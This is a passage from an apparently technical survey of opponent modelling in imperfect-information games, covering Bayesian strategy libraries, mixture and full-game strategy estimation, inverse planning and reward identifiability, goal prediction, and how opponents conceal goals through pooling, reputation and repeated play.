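The courier compared two complete strategies, one for a rival and one for a neutral agent. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) does the same in poker with 1,000 strategies drawn at random from a prior. After each hand, the learner multiplies each strategy's weight by the probability of what the learner saw if the opponent were using that strategy. If the hand ended in a showdown, where both players reveal their cards, that probability depends on how the strategy plays the revealed cards. If someone folded, the learner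 sums over all the cards the opponent might have held.

Southey and colleagues try three ways of using the weights. The learner can play a best response to the whole weighted library, to the most probable candidate, or to one candidate drawn at random according to the weights. The first method, Bayesian best response, is simplified by Ganzfried and Sun's proof that a policy has the same expected payoff against a distribution over strategies as against the average strategy. The average must be taken over whole plans, because some candidates reach a given situation more often than others, and averaging the action probabilities separately in each situation can therefore give the wrong answer.

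In Leduc hold'em, a research version of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting, all three responses earned more over 200 hands than an equilibrium strategy or an established opponent-modelling program. But the opponents came from the same prior as the library, which Southey and colleagues acknowledge is the best possible case for their method. The prior fitted an equilibrium strategy poorly, yet when the opponent played one, a single candidate still received nearly all the weight within 20 hands. Albrecht and Stone point out that such weights only rank the candidates against each other, so even a candidate with all the weight may be badly wrong.

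More data may not help. Ganzfried gives an example from rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent makes each throw with probability 1/3, and the library contains the candidates (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The average of these three is exactly the opponent's strategy, but the weights converge on the first candidate alone because the method assumes that a single candidate produced the entire record.

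The courier can make the same mistake. Suppose a firm tosses a coin each morning to choose between two guards, one who stands at L with probability 0.625 and one with probability 0.2. Over 800 days, the courier finds a guard at L on 330 days, the expected number. By then, library weighting favours "always the 0.625 guard" over "always the 0.2 guard" by more than 400 million to one. If the courier took this as proof of a rival and adopted its security mix, it would earn 3.75 a day, while going through L every day would earn 5.875. A simple statistical test would have caught the error, since the favoured candidate predicts a guard at L on 500 days. Albrecht and Stone describe learners that run such tests and drop a model that keeps failing them.

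Nguyen and colleagues' strategy library mixture estimation assumes that the opponent picks a strategy from a library at random before each play, and it estimates how often the opponent picks each one. The learner starts by giving every strategy equal weight. For each recorded play, it calculates the probability that the opponent was using each strategy. It then averages each strategy's probabilities over all the plays, uses the averages as the new weights, and repeats the process.

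With equal weights, a guard at L is the 0.625 guard with probability 0.758, and a guard at R is the 0.625 guard with probability 0.319. Library weighting compounds this evidence day after day, until one candidate has everything. The mixture method averages it:

(330 · 0.758 + 470 · 0.319) / 800 = 0.5.

The weights correctly stay at one half each, and the courier goes through L. In general the weights move, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that they converge on a mixture that fits the record as well as any mixture can. Even the best mixture may fit poorly, since no mixture of these two guards describes an agent that is at L on 90% of days.

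### Estimating a strategy without a library

Ganzfried's own method estimates what the opponent does at every one of its information sets. The obstacle is that the probability of an observation is a sum of products of action probabilities, so a program that improves its estimate step by step may get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. Ganzfried removes the obstacle by changing the variables. For each sequence s of opponent actions, let yₛ be the product of the probabilities of the actions in it. The probability of an observation is now just a weighted sum of these y's, and the task is to maximise

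Σₛ (αₛ − 1) · log yₛ + Σₜ log(Σ qₛ · yₛ),

where t runs over the recorded plays and the innermost sum covers the sequences that fit play t. The numbers qₛ come from the chance events, and the numbers αₛ, each at least 1, express the prior. The y's must also be consistent: if the opponent can continue a sequence in several ways, the values for the continuations add up to the value for the sequence.

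Every local maximum of this function is also a global maximum. The program takes a small step uphill, moves to the nearest consistent set of y's, and repeats until the steps become negligible. The result is the most probable strategy given the prior and the record, and the learner plays a best response to it.

Ganzfried tested full-game estimation in Kuhn poker, which has three cards and at most one bet, against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the last hand it was earning $0.573 a hand, almost as much as the $0.576 a learner would earn if it knew the opponent's strategy. Bayesian best response with a library of ten strategies earned $0.557. The equilibrium strategy that did best against each opponent averaged only $0.173. In this small game, modelling the opponent mattered much more than the choice of modelling method.

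In larger games the number of sequences becomes a problem. Nguyen and colleagues' other method, observation-induced strategy reconstruction, reduces it by leaving out the parts of the game that the record cannot have touched:

1. For each observation, list the hidden histories that fit it, and keep only the opponent's information sets that occur in them.
2. Divide each play among those histories in proportion to their probability under the current estimate. In Ganzfried and Sun's game, a big bet with a hidden card would count as 10/14 of a bet with a king and 4/14 of a bet with a jack.
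3. Add up the fractional counts, add the prior's counts, and set the probability of each action to its share of the total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops improving.

The opponent's action probabilities keep the values that the prior makes most likely wherever no observation bears on them. This shortcut therefore gives the same answer as solving the full problem with the same prior.

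### Tests in Leduc poker and Deal or No Deal

Nguyen and colleagues compared all four methods in Leduc poker and in Deal or No Deal, a negotiation in which two players make up to three proposals for dividing a few items. Neither player ever sees how the other values the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The libraries held 48 strategies for Leduc and 60 for the negotiation. Some opponents used one library strategy throughout, some picked one at random before each play, and others followed a strategy that no mixture of library strategies could reproduce.

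Nguyen and colleagues measured regret, the expected reward a learner loses by responding to its model rather than to the real opponent. They scaled it so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the result of assuming the opponent acts completely at random. The table shows how many plays were enough to bring regret below 0.07, as a multiple of the number of information sets at which the opponent might have to act. Leduc has 468 of these, so 0.1 means 47 hands and 100 means 46,800.

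| Opponent | Library weighting | Library mixture | Observation-based | Full-game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One library strategy | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 |
| Random choice from the library | never | 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 |
| Outside the library | never | never | 100 | 100 |

With one play per information set, the library mixture brought regret below 0.01 against both kinds of library opponent. The methods without a library did not match that even with a hundred times as many plays, but they did better against opponents outside the library. There, both library methods did about as badly as assuming random play, or worse, however much data they had. With the most data, the observation-based method reached a regret of 0.058 in Leduc and 0.021 in a small version of the negotiation, compared with 0.040 and 0.022 for full-game estimation.

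Real opponents probably fall somewhere between the library opponents and the outside opponents. The library opponents were built from exactly the strategies in the learner's library. The outside opponents had random action probabilities, drawn separately for every information set, so their play in one situation did not help predict their play in another. People and programs usually have habits that carry over from one situation to another.

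The observation-based method's main advantage over full-game estimation is speed. It was 269 times faster on average when the learner moved first and 32 times faster when the learner moved second. With the most data in the small negotiation, full-game estimation took an average of 9.3 hours per fit when the learner moved first. In a larger version, where the opponent can have about 1.7 million action sequences, some full-game fits had not finished after six days. In that version, with the most data and the learner moving first, the library mixture took an average of 19.9 hours, while the observation-based method took 18 minutes.

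For still larger problems, a learner can predict only what it needs without estimating the opponent's whole strategy. *Learning Models of Adversarial Agent Behavior under Partial Observability* (Ye, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to predict the position of a fugitive or smuggler from occasional sightings by a team of pursuers, on simulated maps of about 1,000 by 1,000 squares. The network gives several possible locations with a probability for each. Its predictions fitted the true positions better than the predictions of the other methods tested. However, pursuers who can forecast where the smuggler will be under their present search still don't know how the smuggler would react to a different search.

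### The price of exploring

The guarantees for these methods depend on how the learner acts while collecting data. Nguyen and colleagues require the learner to keep giving every sequence of its own actions some minimum probability on average. Ganzfried requires it to keep using a set of policies whose observations together determine the opponent's strategy, and notes that reaching every opponent information set is not enough. In Ganzfried and Sun's game, for example, the opponent acts with a king or a jack in every hand, but if its card stays hidden, the learner can estimate only the sum of k and j.

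A learner that always plays a best response to its current model may break these conditions. Southey and colleagues saw this in the older program they used for comparison. Its model could come to predict that the opponent always had a winning hand, so the program folded. Folding ended play before a showdown, so the program never observed the cards that would have corrected the model.

Under ordinary poker rules, the learner with the queen could find out the opponent's card by calling. It initially estimates that 4 in 14 big bets come from a jack. A call wins $11 against a jack and loses $11 against a king, for an average loss of $4.71, while folding loses $1. Seeing the card therefore costs about $3.71 more than folding. Calling would be right if more than 5 in 11 big bets came from a jack, but a learner that always folds may never discover that they do. The courier doesn't have this problem,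 because its reward reveals where the other agent stood whichever gate it chose.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of exploration on regret over 4,680 hands of Leduc, with the learner updating its model after every hand. Against opponents outside the library, the observation-based method had an average regret of 0.49 when it always played a best response. When it played randomly 10% of the time at each decision, which satisfies the condition for the guarantee, its regret rose to 1.4. The guarantee applies as the number of plays grows without limit, and 4,680 hands were far too few for the gains from exploration to offset the losses. Random exploration also gathers information crudely, so a more selective method might have increased regret less.

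*Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022) describes a learner that avoids random probing. It starts with an equilibrium strategy and begins to exploit its opponents only when it has enough observations. It learns more slowly than it would by probing, but it plays well in the meantime.

Another approach is to train the learner to seek information about its opponent. In *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a learner against a pool of known opponents and give it a bonus for behaviour that reveals which one it is facing. The bonus is the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct opponent, based only on what the learner has observed. It shrinks to zero during training, so that eventually only the game's own rewards count. Ma and colleagues note that how much exploring is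 worthwhile depends on how many encounters remain. With few left, the learner may do better to settle for an imperfect response.

### Opponents that do not stay fixed

All four estimation methods assume that the opponent uses the same strategy in every hand. The opponent may react to anything that happens within a hand, but not to what happened in earlier hands. Southey and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic but make it anyway, because even fixed opponents were an unsolved problem in full-scale poker. Ganzfried and Sun describe an obvious way for an opponent to violate it: playing very cautiously at first, then turning aggressive once the learner has begun to take advantage.

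A long record can mislead an agent when its rival changes strategy. Suppose that a rival stands at R for 100 days and at L every day after. A courier that estimates the rival's strategy by counting all past days equally will keep going through L until the rival has been there on more than 62.5% of those days. That takes 167 days, during which the courier earns nothing. Giving older days less weight would let it notice the change sooner, but would leave it with less data for estimating the strategy of a rival that had not changed.

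## Inferring what the other agent wants

A record of past play also goes out of date when the game changes. Suppose a new toll cuts the courier's reward at gate L from 10 to 4, while the reward at R stays at 6. In the courier's record, the rival guards L with probability 0.625, so R should now earn 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 a trip. But the rival wants the courier to earn as little as possible, and it now has less reason to guard L. It does best by guarding L with the probability y that makes the two gates equally rewarding. Solving 4(1 − y) = 6y gives y = 0.4, and the courier then earns only 2.4 a trip at either gate. A neutral agent has no reason to change how often it is at each gate, so against it L still earns more than R, 3.2 compared with 1.2.

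A learner that knows the opponent's goal can predict what the opponent will do in a new game before playing any rounds of it. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe modelled how people do this in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Their model infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, then uses the goal to predict what the agent will do in a new situation or under new constraints. A description of a goal is also usually much shorter than a description of a full strategy, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

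### Inverse planning

Planning starts from a goal and works out actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe the reverse, which starts from the actions and works out the goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of goal g after the actions a₁ to aₜ, taken in states s₁ to sₜ, is proportional to

P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · P(a₂ | s₂, g) · … · P(aₜ | sₜ, g).

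The first factor is the prior. For the others, the learner needs a model of how an agent with goal g behaves. The usual choice is noisy rationality, under which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g)), summed over all actions a′.

Q(s, a, g) is the reward an agent with goal g can expect if it takes action a in state s and plans well afterwards. The agent acts at random when β is 0 and picks the best action more reliably as β grows.

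Suppose the agent at the gates could also be a friend, whose reward equals the courier's. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applies inverse planning to goals of this kind, where one agent wants to help or hinder another. The courier has always gone through L (under the original rewards), and the other agent expects it to do so again. A rival then earns 0 by standing at L and −10 by standing at R, while a friend earns 0 at L and 10 at R. With β = 0.2, the rival goes to L with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881 and the friend with probability 0.119. If the courier initially considers all three types equally likely, seeing the agent at L twice makes it fairly sure that the agent is a rival.

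| Type | Probability of standing at L | Belief after one sighting at L | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.935 |
| Neutral | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.048 |
| Friend | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.017 |

The rule can work well in favourable conditions. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports a test in which people moved a cursor towards one of several targets. After calibration on 1,968 movements with known targets, the program identified the target in 74.6% of new movements by a quarter of the way, 91.2% by halfway and 98.7% by three-quarters. But the program had a fixed list of possible targets, and the people had no reason to mislead it.

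### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Some uncertainty about a goal is harmless. If every reward of a perfectly rational agent doubled, or rose by 5, its choices would stay the same in any environment. A less obvious change also leaves behaviour untouched. Take any function h of the state and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′), summed over next states s′,

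where γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step's rewards relative to the present. The extra terms work like a loan: the agent receives h(s) now and repays it through what follows. Its total expected reward from state s changes by h(s) whatever it does, so no comparison between actions changes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result, that behaviour alone identifies a reward function only up to a term of this kind. The ambiguity causes trouble when the environment changes. With new transition probabilities P, the old terms no longer cancel, and two reward functions that explained the past equally well can predict different behaviour.

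An observer may learn even less from behaviour in games. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) points out that a game in which every outcome pays zero fits any equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a less extreme example, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. An observer who sees both always hunt stag, and assumes an equilibrium, learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The observer learns nothing about what a hunter earns when the other hunts hare. In an ordinary stag hunt, nobody can catch a stag alone, so a hunter whose partner switches to hare should switch too. Freihaut and Ramponi construct rewards that fit the same observations but make it best to stay with stag. If the observer is one of the hunters and is thinking of switching to hare,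 it needs to know whether its partner would then do better to switch too.

Players' mistakes can help reveal their payoffs, because a noisily rational agent chooses the better action more often when the difference is large, while a perfectly rational agent always chooses it. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore turn to games with noisy players. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) work out when such play is enough to determine the payoffs of a zero-sum game. They assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player follows the noisy-rationality formula against the other's actual mix of actions.

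Suppose an outsider watches the courier and the rival without knowing the gate values, a for L and b for R. As before, x is the probability that the courier chooses L and y the probability that the rival does. The outsider has two equations:

β · [a(1 − y) − b·y] = ln(x / (1 − x))

β · [a·x − b(1 − x)] = ln(y / (1 − y)).

With a = 10, b = 6 and β = 0.5, the players settle at x = 0.452 and y = 0.649, and solving the equations for a and b recovers 10 and 6. If the players were perfectly rational, they would settle at x = 0.375 and y = 0.625, and both equations would reduce to 0.375a = 0.625b, which determines only the ratio of the gate values. Liao and colleagues prove that the payoffs are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as unknowns. The outsider meets this condition only because it already knows that the courier earns nothing at a guarded gate. Otherwise it would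 have four unknown payoffs and only two equations.

A unique solution can still be hard to estimate. If the outsider's estimate of x is too high by 0.01, a typical error after about 2,500 rounds, it will put the gate values at about 8.7 and 5.2. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study this problem for firms that compete in a changing market. A firm's choices reflect only an average over what its rival might do, so an observer has to see the firm respond to several rival policies. With M states, B possible rival actions and no restriction on the payoffs, the minimum number of policies is (MB − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up, which is three for two states and two actions. The observer also needs data from two environments with different transition probabilities to remove the ambiguity from h.

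In principle, the rival policies can be almost identical, such as entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, but making the differences ten times smaller requires at least a hundred times as much data, or ten thousand times as much if the payoff depends on two rivals jointly. In Liu and Lin's data on US airlines, Southwest was active in 95.4% of cases, which leaves little evidence of how American behaves without it. Even the best-measured effect of a rival on payoffs had an interval nearly six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing the interval to the width of that range would take about 35 times as much data.

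Unlike an economist, a learner can create the missing variation by changing its own policy, because it is the opponent's rival. The changes have to be large, and each has to last long enough for the opponent to respond, so the learner may lose a good deal of reward in the process.

### Errors about rationality become errors about goals

The outsider at the gates also had to know β, because gate values of 20 and 12 with β = 0.25 produce exactly the same play as 10 and 6 with β = 0.5. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe this as confusing a highly rational player in a low-stakes game with an erratic one in a high-stakes game. They remove the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance. If they choose the wrong size, their method still recovers the rewards' relative sizes, which are often enough to model behaviour.

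Mistakes that repeat are more dangerous than a wrong β. Suppose a rival habitually stands at R and takes ten days to notice that the courier always uses L. With β = 0.2, each day at R is 7.4 times as likely from a friend as from a rival, so after ten days the formula gives odds of about 485 million to one that the rival is a friend. The odds are this extreme because the formula counts ten independent mistakes, when the rival made a single mistake that lasted ten days.

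Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect any simple model of human behaviour to be wrong in some way. For example, people often avoid risk, and they discount the future differently from how the standard models assume. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced those errors.

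Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner can't infer both an opponent's rationality and its goal from behaviour alone. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. For any R and any policy, some planner turns R into that policy. For example, an agent that is good at maximising R behaves exactly like one that is equally good at minimising −R. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because the second description is hardly longer than the first. Some useless descriptions are even shorter, such as one in which the agent wants nothing and just happens to act this way.

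This result is a serious problem for a machine meant to give people what they want, but less of one for a learner that only needs to predict its opponent. Maximising R and minimising −R lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so the learner can use either description. Modelling the opponent as an agent that wants nothing is worse, because that model gives no prediction for a new game. To rule it out, the learner has to assume from the start that its opponent is pursuing some goal with reasonable competence.

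### What the opponent believes about the learner

In the example with the friend, the courier knew what the other agent expected. Without that knowledge, the courier may be unable to tell a friend from a rival. Let q be the probability the other agent assigns to the courier choosing L. A rival gains 16q − 6 by standing at L instead of R, and a friend gains 6 − 16q. A rival with q = 0.5 and a friend with q = 0.25 both gain 2, so they stand at L equally often for any β, and the courier can't tell them apart no matter how many times it sees where they stand.

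The courier can better infer what the other agent wants if it knows what that agent has seen. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) extends the inverse-planning rule to infer goals and beliefs together, weighting each belief by how likely the agent's observations were to produce it. If the courier has used L on 90 of its last 100 trips in plain view of the other agent, that agent is unlikely to believe that q = 0.25, and if it keeps standing at L, it is probably a rival.

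Economists have the same difficulty when they infer payoffs from market data. In one example from *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022), a weak assumption about what the players knew left a wide range of possible payoffs, and a stronger assumption greatly narrowed it. The narrower range is better only if the stronger assumption is true. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examines the related problem of separating what an agent wants for itself from its concern for others. It finds that existing methods can reproduce an agent's behaviour while misjudging what it wants for itself.

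### Predicting destinations in a foraging game

When an opponent's goal is a place, a learner can often check afterwards where the opponent went. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) uses this to train a predictor for a game in which two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. The agents see two squares around them in thick fog and five in thin fog, but never through walls. The first to reach a piece of food earns 1, and they share it if they arrive together. One map has five pieces close together in the centre, and the other has seven scattered behind walls.

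The predictor is a neural network that reads up to 50 of the learner's past observations and gives each square a probability of being the opponent's destination. To train it, Petran and Edelkamp labelled each step of finished games with the square where the opponent next found food, or with the opponent's final position if it found no more. During play, the learner receives the predictions as a heatmap laid over its map of walls and food. They compared this learner with a standard program that had no heatmap.

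Both programs trained against a greedy forager, which heads for the nearest food it knows of unless the learner seems closer. Petran and Edelkamp then tested them against this opponent and two others: a forager that picks its targets at random, and a tracker that sees the whole map and tries to reach the learner's nearest food before the learner does. They also compared two training methods. Looking three steps ahead for rewards was generally stable, but the standard program often learned poorly when training looked only one step ahead. In a blindfold test, they replaced the trained learner's heatmap with zeros.

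The table shows how much more food per game the learner with the heatmap collected on the scattered map than the standard program did. An even share on that map is 3.5 pieces.

| Opponent | Vision | Three-step training | Blindfolded | One-step training | Blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy forager | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
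| Random forager | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Random forager | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

After three-step training, the advantage came from the predictions, since without them the learner did worse than the standard program in five of six cases. After one-step training, the learner kept much of its advantage without the predictions, apparently because the predictor had helped it train properly.

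Against the tracker, the advantage after three-step training was too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Petran and Edelkamp attribute this to the tracker's goal. The learner needs a prediction to know which piece of food a forager is heading for, but the tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows. The larger gains against the tracker after one-step training fit this explanation, because most or all of them remained under the blindfold.

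On the map with central food, the heatmap added about half a piece of food per game against all three opponents in thick fog with one-step training. Nearly all of this gain remained with the blindfold on. In the other conditions, the gain was at most 0.23 pieces. Both programs already collected about an even share in those conditions, and losing a race for one piece matters little when another is close by.

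These results come from only three training runs per setting, and some differences are no larger than the spread between runs. The blindfold also gives the learner an input it never received in training, which may account for part of the loss. A simpler aid sometimes worked almost as well as the heatmap. When both programs also had a map of where they believed the food and the opponent to be, the heatmap's gain against the greedy forager on the scattered map fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog.

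### Making the opponent show its goal

A learner can also choose its moves to find out what the opponent wants. *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent* (Asta and Avni, 2026) studies games in which the learner knows exactly how the opponent would pursue each possible goal, but not which goal it has. In one example, a warehouse robot always takes the shortest route to its next package, and a second robot has to avoid it without knowing which package that is.

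In the simplest game, the opponent is either red or blue, and the learner starts in front of two doors. Behind the first door, a red opponent's move takes the learner to its target, but a blue opponent's move makes it lose. Behind the second, the outcomes are reversed. Neither door is safe until the learner knows the opponent's colour, so it first goes to a third position, where red and blue opponents make different moves. Play then returns to the start, and the learner can pick the right door. It must act differently on its two visits to the start, so no policy that looks only at the current position can guarantee a win.

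Asta and Avni prove that deciding whether the learner can guarantee a win, whatever the opponent's goal, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed policy quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They prove this by turning logic puzzles into games. The learner sets a series of variables to true or false, and each possible goal stands for one condition on them. The learner beats an opponent with that goal only if its settings satisfy the condition, so to guarantee a win it must satisfy all the conditions at once.

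The learner must keep track of which goals the opponent might still have. Once the learner's policy is fixed, at most 2k − 1 sets of possible goals can occur when there are k goals. For 20 goals, that is at most 39 sets out of more than a million. The number is small because each move by the opponent either reveals nothing or splits the remaining goals into separate groups, and these groups never overlap again. A winning policy is therefore short enough to write down and check.

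If the learner knows how likely each goal is, it can maximize its chance of winning. In another of Asta and Avni's examples, the opponent is red with probability 1/2, blue with probability 1/3 and green with probability 1/6. The learner's first move reveals only whether the opponent is blue. If it is, the learner wins for certain. Otherwise the learner assumes red, which is now right with probability 3/4. Its overall chance of winning is 1/3 + 2/3 · 3/4 = 5/6. This is inverse planning with an opponent that never makes mistakes, so each move either rules a goal out or leaves it possible.

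For larger games, Asta and Avni turn the search for the best policy into an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem for which good software exists. The main constraint is that the learner must act the same way against two possible goals until the opponent's moves distinguish them. Randomising can help, as it did for the courier. If the learner faces two doors and cannot test the opponent first, choosing by coin toss wins half the time.

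The model also allows some changes of goal, such as the warehouse robot getting a new target after each delivery. Even then, checking a policy remains quick when the learner only has to reach a target of its own. If the opponent can choose among several routes to the same goal, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder.

The first move in the red and blue game works because the opponent's strategy for each goal is fixed, so a red opponent can't make the blue move to hide its goal. Being observed also doesn't change the opponent's goal. By contrast, the fugitives and smugglers simulated by Ye and colleagues may change their route or even their destination when their pursuers detect them, so a sighting that reveals their goal can also lead them to change it.

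## Opponents that gain from hiding their goals

Unlike the red opponent in Asta and Avni's game, a real opponent may know that the learner is watching, and make a blue move if it gains more from misleading the learner than it loses by making the move. Inverse planning then leads the learner to the wrong conclusion, because it assumes that the opponent chooses each action for its direct effect and not for what the learner will infer from it.

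In game theory, types pool when they act alike, so an observer learns nothing about the type from their actions, and separate when they act differently, so the observer can identify the type. Many cases fall in between. If a rival stands at L somewhat more often than a neutral agent does, the courier gets a little evidence at each meeting but no proof.

### What imitation costs the courier's rival

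Suppose the courier meets the other agent twice and chooses L both times. A rival could imitate the neutral agent in the first round, standing at L with probability 0.2, and then wait at L in the second. The courier would earn 8 on average in the first round and 0 in the second, for a total of 8. If the rival instead played its minimax mix in both rounds, standing at L with probability 0.625, the courier would average 3.75 per round, for a total of 7.5. The rival wants the courier's total to be small, so imitation is slightly worse for it.

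That changes if the second round matters more. Multiply its rewards by k. The courier still earns 8 if the rival imitates, but 3.75 + 3.75k if the rival plays its mix, so imitation is better for the rival when

3.75(1 + k) > 8, which gives k > 1.13.

A second round worth about 14% more than the first is enough.

Imitation also makes the courier's observations less informative. Suppose the courier starts with a probability of 0.5 that the other agent is a rival, then finds that agent at R. If the courier expects rivals to play the minimax mix, this probability falls to 0.319. If it knows that a rival would imitate the neutral agent in the first round, it learns nothing from the observation and should keep the probability at 0.5.

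This calculation compares two of the rival's plans against a courier that never changes its policy, and it does not find an equilibrium. A courier that expected the trick might avoid L in the second round. If the courier is sure to choose L, the rival does better than under either plan by occupying L at once.

### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The standard solution for games in which actions can reveal types is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for every type of every player and a belief for every information set, and it has to meet two conditions:

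- from every information set onwards, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, given the player's belief there;
- the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, wherever the strategies give that information set a positive probability.

The beliefs and strategies depend on each other, so we have to solve for both together. We can do this by hand in the two-round courier game. Suppose the courier again starts with a belief of 0.5, and the rival knows this.

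In the second round, if the courier's belief that it faces a rival is below 0.53, it chooses L, and a rival waits there and concedes nothing. If the belief is above 0.53, the courier plays its security mix and a rival concedes 3.75k. In the first round, the courier chooses L whatever the rival's strategy is. Even if a rival always stood at L, the probability of finding the other agent there would be 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6, which is below the 0.625 above which R is the better gate. A rival therefore concedes nothing in the first round by standing at L and 10 by standing at R.

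If k is below 10/3.75, or about 2.67, the rival goes straight to L. When the courier meets the agent there, its belief rises to 0.833, and it plays its security mix in the second round. The rival concedes 3.75k in total, which is less than the 10 it would concede by standing at R first.

If k is above 2.67, the rival hides its goal. It stands at L in the first round with probability 0.227, almost as rarely as the neutral agent, and the courier's belief ends up at either 0.53 or 0.49. The rival can't imitate the neutral agent exactly, because a sighting at L would then leave the courier's belief at 0.5, and the rival would do better to stand at L every time. At 0.227, a sighting at L makes both gates equally good for the courier. The courier can then choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the rival concede 10 in the second round, as much as it would have conceded by standing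 at R in the first.

Hiding therefore becomes worthwhile at 2.67, not 1.13. The earlier comparison understated what the rival gives up by hiding because it used the minimax mix as the alternative. The rival's real alternative was to take L while the courier still expected it to be empty.

### Reputation over many rounds

With more rounds ahead, even a small doubt about the opponent's type can support a long period of pooling. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, study a monopolist that faces possible competitors one after another. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it gets b when the monopolist gives way and b − 1 when the monopolist fights, where b is between 0 and 1. An ordinary, or "weak", monopolist gets 0 if it gives way, −1 if it fights, and more than 1 if the competitor stays out.

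If everyone knows that the monopolist is weak, threats don't work. The monopolist has no reason to fight the last competitor, since there is no later one to deter. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever happened earlier, so there is no reason to fight the one before it either, and so on back to the first. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than give way, and let b be 1/2. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, every competitor except the last three stays out, however long the series is. A weak monopolist would fight any of the early ones if they entered, just as a strong one would.

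Pooling breaks down near the end. The third-last competitor enters, and a weak monopolist fights it with probability 1/3. If the competitor meets a fight, the next one raises its belief in a strong monopolist from 0.1 to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 1/3) = 0.25.

A learner in the position of these competitors would have trouble testing its beliefs. Early in the series neither type of monopolist would give way, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what competitors should conclude if one did. Kreps and Wilson assume that competitors would take it as proof of weakness. They note that some milder reactions would also sustain the equilibrium, but that if the reaction were too mild, a weak monopolist would prefer to give way. The equilibrium therefore depends on how competitors would interpret an event that never happens in it, which a learner couldn't find out from any record of play.

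An opponent can also build a reputation for being harmless. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) describes how an agent with uncertain motives earns trust by supplying accurate information or useful services, and when the agent gains by exploiting that trust. The courier's rival does much the same when it stays away from L until the stakes rise.

### Repeated games with one informed player

In reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much of its private information an opponent should use in a very long game, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015).

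In their model, one of two zero-sum games, A or B, is chosen at random, and only one player is told which. The two then play that game repeatedly. Each sees the other's actions, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs. Here the informed player is the opponent and the uninformed player is the learner. The opponent wants to maximize its long-run average payoff.

Let p be the learner's initial probability that the game is A. If the opponent never used its information, the two would in effect be playing the average of A and B. The value of that game to the opponent is

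u(p) = max over x of min over y of Σ x(i) · y(j) · [p · A(i, j) + (1 − p) · B(i, j)],

where x and y give the probabilities of the opponent's action i and the learner's action j. Aumann and Maschler proved that the value of the long game is cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph, it is the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of u.

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents the three classic examples of these games, all with p = 1/2. The opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column.

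In the example where the opponent should reveal nothing, the opponent scores 1 at Top-Left in game A and at Bottom-Right in game B, and 0 everywhere else. It could play Top in A and Bottom in B, and would then average 1/2 in the first round. But this tells the learner which game they are playing, so the learner can choose the column that gives the opponent 0 in every later round. If the opponent instead tosses a coin to choose its row in every round, whichever game it is, it averages 1/4 a round. Here u(p) = p(1 − p), which is concave, so cav u is the same as u.

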